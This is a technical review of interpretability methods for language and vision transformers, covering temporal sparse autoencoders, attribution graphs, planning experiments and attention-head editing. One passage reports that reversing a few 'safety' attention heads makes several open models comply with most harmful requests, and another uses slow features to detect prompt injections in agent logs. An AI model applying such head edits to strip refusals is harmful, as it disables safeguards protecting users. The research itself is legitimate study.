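An image has hundreds of patches, so a graph with a separate node for every feature at every patch would be too large to read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the graph by using SAE features from the residual stream at every layer, without separate nodes for attention, and by averaging each feature's activation over all tokens. Error nodes represent what the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

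The importance of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u\to d) = \nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the mean logit and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The formula estimates how far the difference between $u$ and its median affects $m$ through $d$. The method then picks the $k$ most important features in the last layer, picks the $k$ features in the layer before that matter most to them, and continues back to the first layer.

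Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the method also corrects them by pruning and rescaling some backward paths. The table shows results for 1,500 ImageNet images as percentages averaged over circuits of different sizes. Results for random circuits are in parentheses.

| Measure | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score kept by the circuit alone | 94.1 (30.2) | 85.1 (27.5) | 82.3 (27.0) |
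| Class score lost without the circuit | 99.6 (78.1) | 99.8 (90.1) | 99.7 (84.4) |
| Average drop in later circuit features after removing those in one layer | 54.5 (35.6) | 54.8 (33.9) | 53.8 (31.1) |

The first row is strong evidence that the selected features are sufficient for much of the prediction. The second row is less informative because removing random features also eliminates most of the class score. The third row tests the route itself. The circuits do clearly better than random ones, although random removals also weaken later features considerably.

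The edges come from the original network's gradients, so there is no substitute layer to introduce a shortcut. However, a gradient only approximates the effect of a large change. Averaging over tokens also hides where in the image a feature occurs and how information moves between patches.

### Can the maps between layers make a decomposition unique?

Extra layers give these methods more data, but none of the methods guarantees that two training runs will find the same features. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) proposes to get this guarantee from how activations change between layers. However, its theorem identifies a set of eigenvalues, not a set of features.

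They treat depth as time and write a token's next residual-stream vector as $x_{\ell+1}=F(x_\ell,u_\ell)$, where the attention output $u_\ell$ counts as an outside input. They then choose a list of functions $\Psi(x)$ and study how their values change from layer to layer. With a suitable list, the change is linear even though $F$ is not. For example, suppose a layer without attention turns $(a,b)$ into $(0.5a,\ b+a^2)$. The three functions $a$, $b$ and $a^2$ become $0.5a$, $b+a^2$ and $0.25a^2$. Each new value is a linear combination of the old ones, so a matrix $A$ with eigenvalues 0.5, 1 and 0.25 describes the change. This is the idea behind the Koopman operator, a standard tool for studying dynamical systems.

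Replacing the three functions with independent combinations of them changes the entries of $A$ but not its eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the eigenvalues can be estimated from $M$ samples with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$.

The most important assumption is that the list is closed, meaning that each function's next value is a combination of the functions in the list. In the example, leaving out $a^2$ would break this assumption. Real dictionaries satisfy it only approximately. Dhor and Chen designed a dictionary for this purpose, and its relative error was 0.30 on GPT-2 Small, 0.18 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.15 on Qwen3-8B-Base. More data does not remove the resulting bias.

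Closure also doesn't imply the update $\Psi(x_{\ell+1})=A\Psi(x_\ell)+Bu_\ell$, which the paper presents as exact. If attention changes $a$ to $a+u$, then $a^2$ becomes $a^2+2au+u^2$. The functions 1, $a$ and $a^2$ are closed for any fixed $u$, but the term $2au$ depends on both $a$ and $u$, so it fits neither $A\Psi(x_\ell)$ nor $Bu_\ell$. Averaging over attention outputs still gives a well-defined $A$, but the linear update is no longer exact.

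Another assumption is that the attention outputs are uncorrelated with the functions of the state. This is doubtful because attention reads the same residual stream. In the three models, the strongest correlation between a combination of the functions and a combination of the attention outputs was between 0.82 and 0.96. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of attention that the state could predict, the eigenvalues moved by five to nine times the sampling noise. The two conventions therefore identify different objects, and Dhor and Chen say they cannot fully justify either.

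The proof also requires the attention outputs to vary in every input direction. In Qwen3-8B-Base, these outputs have 4,096 dimensions, but their total variance is only about 11 times the variance along the direction in which they vary most. The experiments therefore keep only 64 directions. The assumption that no two eigenvalues are equal matters less because a second version of the theorem does not need it.

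The measured eigenvalues became more stable with more data. The error fell as $M^{-0.51}$ on Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the predicted rate, but more slowly on GPT-2 Small ($M^{-0.29}$) and Gemma 2 2B ($M^{-0.33}$). The eigenvalues depend on the chosen functions as well as the model. Dhor and Chen compared three versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in random seed. They did this at three depths, and their test classed the models as different in all nine comparisons.

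Stable eigenvalues did little to help interpret how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to finish a sentence. Removing eight directions associated with the eigenvalues reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most relevant directions on different samples, the selections overlapped by only 0.29. They conclude that the identifiable object is not the interpretable one.

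They nevertheless argue that SAEs vary between runs because SAE training doesn't enforce closure, and that tuning can't remove this variation. This doesn't follow, because closure is one of the conditions sufficient for their theorem, and features might be identifiable for other reasons, such as sparsity. Their measurements also depend on which SAE features they select. The most frequently active features were about twice as far from closure as the specially designed dictionary, but the features with the highest variance were closer to it.

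The most direct test of using the map between layers was to train TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with a penalty for violating closure. At the same sparsity, the penalty made the eigenvalues more reproducible, reducing the difference between those from separate samples by 41%. But it made the features less reproducible, lowering their average similarity across seeds from 0.53 to 0.43.

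## Does information from other tokens improve the concepts?

A transcoder or crosscoder can draw on several layers, but it still encodes each token separately. By the middle of a model, attention has already mixed information from many earlier tokens into each vector, so neighbouring vectors are similar. Several research groups have used this similarity to look for features that last longer than a word, such as topics and events. Their methods find such features more reliably than ordinary SAEs do, but they assume that meaning changes slowly through a text, and none uses the model's attention weights. In vision transformers, the mixing between patches makes concepts harder to locate, and it is still unclear how much attention weights help.

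### What an ordinary SAE assumes about neighbouring tokens

The training loss of an SAE adds up one term per token, and nothing in it links the tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this loss as Bayesian estimation. The sparsity penalty $R$ then corresponds to a prior over the codes $z_1,\dots,z_T$ of a text:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t}\exp(-\lambda R(z_t)).$$

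This prior treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution. It also implies that token 500 needs about as many features as token 5.

In real activations from two language models, however, Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally, grew steadily with a token's position. The subspace spanned by the vectors of the previous 500 tokens also contained up to 80% of the current vector's variance. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 22% on average.

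A wrong prior doesn't necessarily ruin the features, because each activation already contains context that an SAE can learn to represent. But *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that ordinary SAEs leave out some lasting information. After a feature fired, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Adding a feature's past activations to the reconstruction of later tokens also reduced the error, but only if those activations came from the same document.

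### Predicting part of the activation from earlier tokens

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, gives each token two codes. The predictable code $p_t$ contains what the earlier tokens can supply, and the novel code $n_t$ contains the rest. With row vectors and a shared dictionary $D$,

$$\hat x_t=(p_t+n_t)D,$$

$$p_t=\text{Attn}\big(\phi(x_tD^\top);\ \phi(x_1D^\top),\dots,\phi(x_{t-1}D^\top)\big),$$

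$$n_t=\sigma\big((x_t-p_tD)D^\top\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a ReLU, and $\sigma$ keeps only the largest entries. The attention step uses the current token as its query and the earlier tokens as its keys. Training minimises the average of $\|x_t-\hat x_t\|_2^2+\lambda R(n_t)$, so only the novel code has to be sparse.

Suppose a dictionary has one atom for "story about a dragon" and another for the word "and", at right angles to each other. Two earlier tokens have dragon activations of 4 and 2, and the attention step weights them 0.75 and 0.25, so it predicts a dragon activation of 3.5. If the current vector contains 3.5 of the dragon atom and 2 of the "and" atom, the novel code only has to supply the "and" activation of 2.

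This attention is part of the analysis tool, and its query, key and value matrices are trained together with the dictionary. It doesn't copy the attention pattern of any head in the language model, so it can use information from a token that the language model did not use. It also doesn't make a true forecast, because the query is computed from the same activation it is supposed to predict. "Predictable" here means that this part of the vector can be expressed using the earlier tokens once the vector is known.

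Lubana and colleagues trained the method on activations for a billion tokens from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. Most of the predictable part is apparently a large component that changes little from token to token.

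The predictable codes followed events in stories. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. SAE codes and novel codes showed little similarity in either case. Some of this difference comes from how the codes are computed, since a predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens and so varies more smoothly than a code for one token.

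Another experiment used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". In each version, they measured how similar the codes of the subject, verb and object were. These similarities hardly changed between versions for predictable codes, but they changed greatly for SAE codes. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code captures the correct parse. But a code that was insensitive to the ambiguity would also give the same similarities.

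In the most convincing experiment, the model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words such as "apple" and "car", so it could learn only from the text which words were neighbours. The first two principal components of the predictable codes showed the layout of the graph, while the other codes showed it only partly. The researchers then intervened by replacing the last token's position in this layout with another node's. With predictable codes, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. The same edit did not work with SAE codes or novel codes.

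Training can also fail because the two codes compete to explain the activation. In Llama, the novel code often dominated until Lubana and colleagues replaced its TopK rule with BatchTopK. At a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the predictable code never became dominant. They suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

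### Making neighbouring tokens share features

Temporal SAEs keep the usual encoder and decoder and change only the training loss. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level information. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the other 80% help with what remains. If $u_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code of token $t$ in text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the loss also includes

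$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(u_t^{(i)},u_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s(u_t^{(i)},u_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

and a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. The loss is low when a token's high-level code resembles the previous token's code more than it resembles codes from other texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts matters because identical codes everywhere would otherwise be a perfect solution.

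To find out what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better on the first two tasks than BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which also train a smaller group of features to reconstruct the input by itself. On part of speech, Temporal SAEs did as well or nearly as well as the others. The subject result is the most informative, because the loss directly rewards codes that reveal which text a token came from, which makes the result for identifying the question less surprising.

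The trade-off is clearer in variants of the method. The table gives changes in classifier performance relative to the standard Temporal SAE on Pythia-160m, using five features per classifier.

| Variant | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the features are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Match a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
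| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Pushing harder for long-lasting features loses grammatical information and barely improves prediction of the text's subject. The features were also better for steering, at least in a test of 30. They changed the meaning of the output while keeping it coherent, whereas steering with other SAEs often made the model repeat a word.

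### A timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues object that both methods decide in advance which part of the code should carry context. Their Persistent SAE lets every feature learn how long to last. A sparse encoder first gives feature $j$ an activation $a_j^{(t)}$, which then updates a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_jh_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. Training sets one coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. If the feature doesn't fire again, its state halves in about 7 tokens with $\lambda_j=0.9$ and about 69 tokens with $\lambda_j=0.99$. The states of most features decayed quickly, while a small number decayed very slowly.

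None of the three methods loses much reconstruction accuracy in its creators' own tests. The table compares each with a BatchTopK SAE from the same study.

| Method and study | Model | Variance explained | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, web text | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues | Pythia-160m | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.76 |
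| Temporal SAE, Luo and colleagues | Pythia-160m | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Temporal SAE, Luo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues | Pythia-160m | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The codes are not equally sparse, however. The predictable code in Temporal Feature Analysis has no sparsity limit, and Persistent SAEs used about 22 active entries per token where the others used 19 or 20. Luo and colleagues report that Persistent SAEs stay within the range of ordinary SAEs when limited to 20 active entries. They also report better reconstruction than Temporal Feature Analysis at an equal budget, although persistence adds only about 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention step in Temporal Feature Analysis.

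Tests of Temporal SAEs gave mixed results. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Pythia-160m, they got 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level features. Luo and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level features. On Gemma 2 2B, both studies got 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level features. The intended division between high-level and low-level features may therefore depend on details of training.

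To test for semantic information, Luo and colleagues joined MMLU passages on different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. A classifier using only the slowest features of a Persistent SAE did nearly as well as one using features chosen with the subject labels. Adding a moving average to an already trained SAE did not give the same benefit, so it helps to learn the features and their timescales together.

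The slow features were harder to explain from individual examples. Their automatic explanations scored 0.84 on Pythia-160m and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for fast features. Fast features tended to fire on nouns and often matched letters or grammatical patterns, while slow ones fired more on punctuation and conjunctions. Luo and colleagues did not run the part-of-speech test in their main experiments, so it is hard to say whether Persistent SAEs preserve syntax better than Temporal SAEs.

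Luo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). A classifier trained at the end of the suspicious text could still detect the injection from slow features hundreds of tokens later, when detection from ordinary SAE features had fallen towards chance. But the running state stores old activations, so it could preserve information that Gemma's current activation no longer contains.

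Their second experiment partly answers this concern. They asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activation along the directions of the relevant slow features. This changed its answer more than pushing along ordinary SAE directions did. The model therefore responds to these directions, but the test doesn't show that it had kept the information there for hundreds of tokens.

### Coding passages instead of tokens

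Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that all token-level methods, including Temporal SAEs, have the wrong target. Because these methods still have to reconstruct each token, they use much of their limited code for wording and formatting. Wang and colleagues instead average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average as a single sparse code. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average, while another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately.

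They trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with 65,536 features and compared them with two token-level SAEs trained on the same billion tokens. In a random sample of 1,000, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at finding a passage's neighbour when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. This test closely matches Cross-Chunk's training task, so it favours that method.

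A test of reasoning features supports the criticism better. A feature for backtracking should respond when someone abandons a plan, not merely to the word "wait". When Wang and colleagues removed such cue words but kept the change of plan, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the passages, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which covered several kinds of reasoning, but much of that success may have depended on cue words.

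Averaging discards information about position. A chunk code can show that a passage contains backtracking, but not at which token, so it is of little use for tracing how the model moves information between tokens.

### Why concept maps become diffuse in vision transformers

Several older methods for explaining image classifiers apply NMF to convolutional networks. These networks produce a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and often average them before a final linear layer. If a factor is active where a dog's ears are, removing it from those vectors directly changes the class score.

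In vision transformers, attention mixes information between patches, so the vector at the position of the ears may contain much information about other parts of the image as well. Many of these models also predict the class from the class token instead of the average of the patch vectors.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) tests a method from this family, Language-Anchored Decomposition, on both kinds of network. A language model first proposes 25 visual phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears". CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches each image region. These scores form a fixed code matrix $S$, and the method learns only a non-negative dictionary $D$ that minimises $\|A-SD\|_F^2$, where the rows of $A$ are the regions' activations. To explain a new image, the method keeps $D$ fixed and fits new non-negative codes.

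The table shows results on 500 ImageNet classes. Agreement is the share of predictions that stay the same when reconstructed activations replace the originals. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added back, and deletion measures how far it falls as they are removed. Higher is better for all three.

| Network | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
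| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The transformer may use these concepts even though the deletion score is near zero. The method changed only the patch vectors near the end of the network and left the class token intact, and by then that token already contained most of the information the classifier needed. Akash and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two deletion scores.

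The same problem makes the high agreement and insertion scores less impressive. If the class token is enough for the prediction, these scores could be high even when the patches are poorly reconstructed. Poor reconstruction is plausible because the method, like plain NMF, can't produce negative coordinates.

The concept maps are better evidence of a real difficulty. On convolutional networks, the map for a phrase usually highlighted the right part of the object. On the transformer, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The maps for some colour and texture concepts, such as a banana's "yellow peel", still highlighted the right place.

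Akash and colleagues recommend analysing the class token's attention instead. The patch-level decomposition of CLIP by Gandelsman and colleagues already does this, and it located whole objects well. Vision transformers therefore retain location, but it may be easier to recover from what the class token reads than from the patch vectors alone.

### Weighting concept scores by attention

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses the class token's recorded attention to measure how much a known concept matters to a class. It builds on TCAV, in which a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with a concept, such as stripes, from those of images without it. The direction $v_C$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The gradient of a class score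 along $v_C$ estimates whether more of the concept would raise the score.

Eggen and colleagues calculate this separately for every token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and multiply the result by the average attention that the class token gives it:

$$S_i=\Big(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\ell h}_{\text{CLS},i}\Big)\,\big(\nabla_{x_i^\ell}\,g_k\big)\cdot v_C .$$

Here $g_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $H$ is the number of heads. The final score is the fraction of images from the class for which the average of $S_i$ over tokens is positive.

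The weighting can change whether an image counts for or against a concept. Suppose three patches have gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2 along the concept direction. Their sum is −0.1, which counts against the concept. If the class token gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.13, which counts in its favour.

Eggen and colleagues chose these weights because of how attention and concept sensitivity changed across layers. In early layers, the class token attended to all patches about equally, while concept sensitivity varied a lot between patches. In deep layers, attention concentrated on a few patches and concept sensitivity became more uniform, possibly because attention had spread the concept's information. Attention can then distinguish between patches when the gradients no longer do.

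The attention weights may not add new information. The gradient for a patch already passes through the attention that carries the patch's influence to the class token, so multiplying by attention may count some of that influence twice. The evaluation follows the original TCAV protocol, which tests whether a concept's score differs reliably from 0.5. A concept can pass this test even if attention doesn't make its score more accurate.

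### The model's attention or a general assumption

The measured gains on text come from methods that don't use the model's own attention. Temporal SAEs rely on neighbouring tokens sharing a topic, Persistent SAEs on features fading at steady rates, and chunk-level SAEs on a passage having a common meaning. Temporal Feature Analysis is more flexible, but it learns its attention from the activations alone. All four could be applied to a recurrent network, even one without attention. They are useful for finding topics and events, but they can't show how the transformer moved that information from one token to another.

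The evidence for recorded attention is narrower. It includes the object maps from CLIP and a preliminary finding by Jermyn and colleagues that features were easier to interpret when training included the model's attention patterns. One could test this directly on text by replacing the learned attention in Temporal Feature Analysis with a combination of the model's recorded patterns, keeping the dictionary and sparsity the same. If the predictable codes still followed events and the graph edits worked for more than four of the nine nodes, the gain would come from the architecture.

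## What have these methods found in real models?

Researchers have used attribution graphs to study how language models recall facts and plan ahead, and they have traced some of CLIP's mistakes to individual attention heads. In the best cases, editing a few features or heads changes the model's behaviour as expected and leaves most other behaviour intact. But most of these cases involve simple tasks or hand-picked examples, and the same methods sometimes fail on closely related problems, such as Spanish articles instead of English ones, or age bias instead of gender bias.

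### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence about a feature or head is a readable label, which shows only that someone can describe what the component seems to respond to. TextSpan's lists are such labels. Prediction is stronger evidence, because the component's activity has to match what the model does on new inputs. The strongest evidence is a targeted intervention, in which researchers change the component and the model's behaviour changes as the label implies, with few side effects.

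A component can predict behaviour without causing it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked language models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They used a small classifier to predict, from only the activations at the end of the prompt, which of four common animals would appear. On Llama 3 8B, its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced those activations, at all layers, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

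### Recall and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the attribution graphs introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They used the graphs to form hypotheses, which they tested by suppressing or adding features in the model.

One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained "Texas" features as an intermediate step, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then ran the kind of test on the original model that the "Lisbon" example showed was needed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with ones for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

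In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The model had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance and written the line to fit it.

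In both cases, interventions had the expected effect, but a changed answer on one prompt doesn't show how common the mechanism is. According to Seven Mental's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an online summary of the study, attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. The published cases are therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work this way, but not that it usually does.

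### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits that word (backward planning). Suppose an "Austin" feature is active after "The capital of Texas" and later causes the model to write "Austin". This is forward planning but probably not backward planning, because a model can write the next word, "is", without knowing the capital.

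Hanna and Ameisen's main tasks require a model to choose a small grammatical word that depends on a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". They built attribution graphs with a separate transcoder for each layer, and found "accountant" features that activated features for saying "an".

To test these features on many prompts, the researchers selected them automatically. A planning feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either raise the score of the planned word or have that word in five of its ten strongest examples. The researchers then set the planning features to zero on prompts a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong.

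| Task | Prompts | Behaviour as models grow | Effect of editing planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | recall of "an" rises from zero to over 80% | large for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is" becomes perfect at 8 billion parameters | clear for "is" only |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | 411 | recall of "la" improves but never exceeds 60% | little |

The small models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not due to a missing answer. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some planning features, and strengthening these features improved their choice of "an".

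An "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly rather than through later features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by editing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through later features. They also edited equal numbers of random active features. Setting these to zero occasionally hurt performance, but strengthening them didn't help.

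The English results therefore reach the level of a targeted intervention, at least for these tasks, but the Spanish results don't, mainly because the graphs contained few planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen 3's weaker Spanish may be responsible. They also tested measure words in Chinese, which the models handle well. These words depend on the noun that follows, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When they swapped planning features among ten sentences, the models switched to the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. Ten sentences are too few to say much about Chinese as a whole.

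### Planning a whole line

The same models showed much less planning when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The model with 14 billion parameters completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. The researchers then built graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

In the larger models, features for being near the end of a line caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. These heads copied rhyme features from there, such as features for the vowel and final consonant of "stayed". Suppressing either the features for the end of the first line or those for being near the end of the second line reduced rhyming from 100% to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Redirecting attention away from the end of the first line in just five heads also reduced rhyming to far below 100%, though it stayed 20 to 30 points higher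 than when the features were suppressed. These tests support the explanation of what the heads copy and why they attend there.

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and added those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written under this intervention, then had the model complete them with the intervention still applied. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written under the intervention did not seem to lead up to that rhyme any better than the originals.

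In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", appeared before the model wrote that word. Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the 14-billion-parameter model write a whole phrase, such as "in the night". But only 10% of its outputs contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and had wording adapted to that word.

The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku could reflect differences in size or training. It may also be smaller than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues describe chosen examples, while Hanna and Ameisen report averages over many couplets.

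### Finding and rescaling heads for a concept

Attribution graphs take a prompt and look for the concepts involved. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start with a concept and look for the heads that write it. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery, represents the concept as a vector $v$. This can be an SAE decoder vector, the output weights of an image class, or the average activation on relevant prompts, sometimes minus the average on contrasting ones. Each head gets the score

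$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\cos\big(\text{head}^{l,h}(p),\,v\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of inputs that contain the concept and $\text{head}^{l,h}(p)$ is the head's output at a chosen token. The 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores form a "module". Su and colleagues then multiply the outputs of these heads by a number $s$. A value above 1 should strengthen the concept, and a negative value should reverse the heads' contribution.

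The score is quick to compute, but cosine similarity ignores the size of a head's output, so a head with a very small output can still score highly. The score also misses heads that affect the concept only through later layers.

| Concept | Model | Heads | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, reversed | Gemma 2 2B | 5 | French answers to French questions | 85.35% | 1.66% |
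| Reasoning, strengthened | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | GSM8K school mathematics | 84.61% | 85.44% |
| Reasoning, strengthened | Gemma 7B | 5 | GSM8K school mathematics | 54.36% | 56.71% |
| Safety, reversed | Llama 2 7B | 10 | successful harmful requests | 0.0% | 71.1% |
| Safety, reversed | Qwen 7B | 10 | successful harmful requests | 7.0% | 78.0% |
| Safety, reversed | Gemma 7B | 10 | successful harmful requests | 8.2% | 84.3% |

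The result for French is large and specific. All five heads are in the later layers, which fits earlier evidence that multilingual models choose the output language late. The method depended on an SAE to supply the "French" direction. Steering with that direction itself reduced French answers to 3.98% at the best setting.

Side effects were easier to see for another SAE concept, "San Francisco". With that concept's heads reversed, the model included New York City and London when asked for five Californian cities. Su and colleagues suspect that the SAE feature covers more than one idea. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 10,000 made the model repeat the city's name, but such an extreme change is poor evidence about what the heads normally do.

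For reasoning, there were few side effects but also little improvement. Scores on tests of common sense and programming changed by less than two points. On GSM8K, Llama correctly answered about 11 more of the 1,319 test questions. Such a small gain is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues chose $s$ with a grid search and built the concept vector from the first 100 test questions, without their answers.

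The safety heads affect whether a model refuses. Rescaling these heads was not always more effective than an earlier method, which removes a single direction from the weights and had success rates of 22.6%, 79.2% and 73.0% on the same three models. The success rate also doesn't measure how well a model kept its other abilities.

Su and colleagues tested side effects more directly in an image classifier, ViT-B/32. They chose three heads for each ImageNet class. Reversing those heads reduced accuracy on the chosen class to zero on average, while accuracy on the full validation set stayed largely intact. Overall accuracy fell more for some classes than for others, perhaps because similar classes share heads. This case and the French one come closest to a targeted intervention.

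### Gender and age bias in CLIP

Removing the output of a CLIP head that carries information about gender might make the model's predictions less stereotyped. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, tested this on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. They decomposed CLIP's image vector into the outputs of individual heads and compared each head's average output for an occupation with text vectors for occupations, genders and age groups. They also added the occupation, gender and age terms to TextSpan's pool of descriptions.

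For each occupation, they measured how much the predictions differed between groups with Cramér's $V$,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}} .$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the usual test statistic for a table of $G$ groups and $K$ predicted occupations, and $N$ is the number of images. $V$ is 0 if all groups receive the same mix of predictions. With two groups, it is 1 if no occupation is predicted for both groups.

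The unedited model showed significant gender differences in 19 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The method selected four heads, all in the last four layers. Mean-ablating their direct contributions reduced $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 over the affected occupations, and overall accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers left $V$ unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

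The average effect was small, but it was much larger for doctors. Removing one head in the last layer increased the share of female doctors the model classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%. Removing all four heads raised the share to 29.6% and lowered $V$ for this occupation from 0.399 to 0.212. TextSpan's descriptions of the most influential head included "A photo of a woman", which is consistent with the intervention's results.

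However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the same gender cue had helped the model recognise many of them. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the method for diagnosis, not for removing bias.

The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds on the same images they used for evaluation, and kept the one that minimised $V$ without lowering accuracy. The random sets were not tuned this way. Since one head causes most of the effect, a search over arbitrary sets might also have found it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that this head affects gendered predictions than that the selection method would find the right heads elsewhere.

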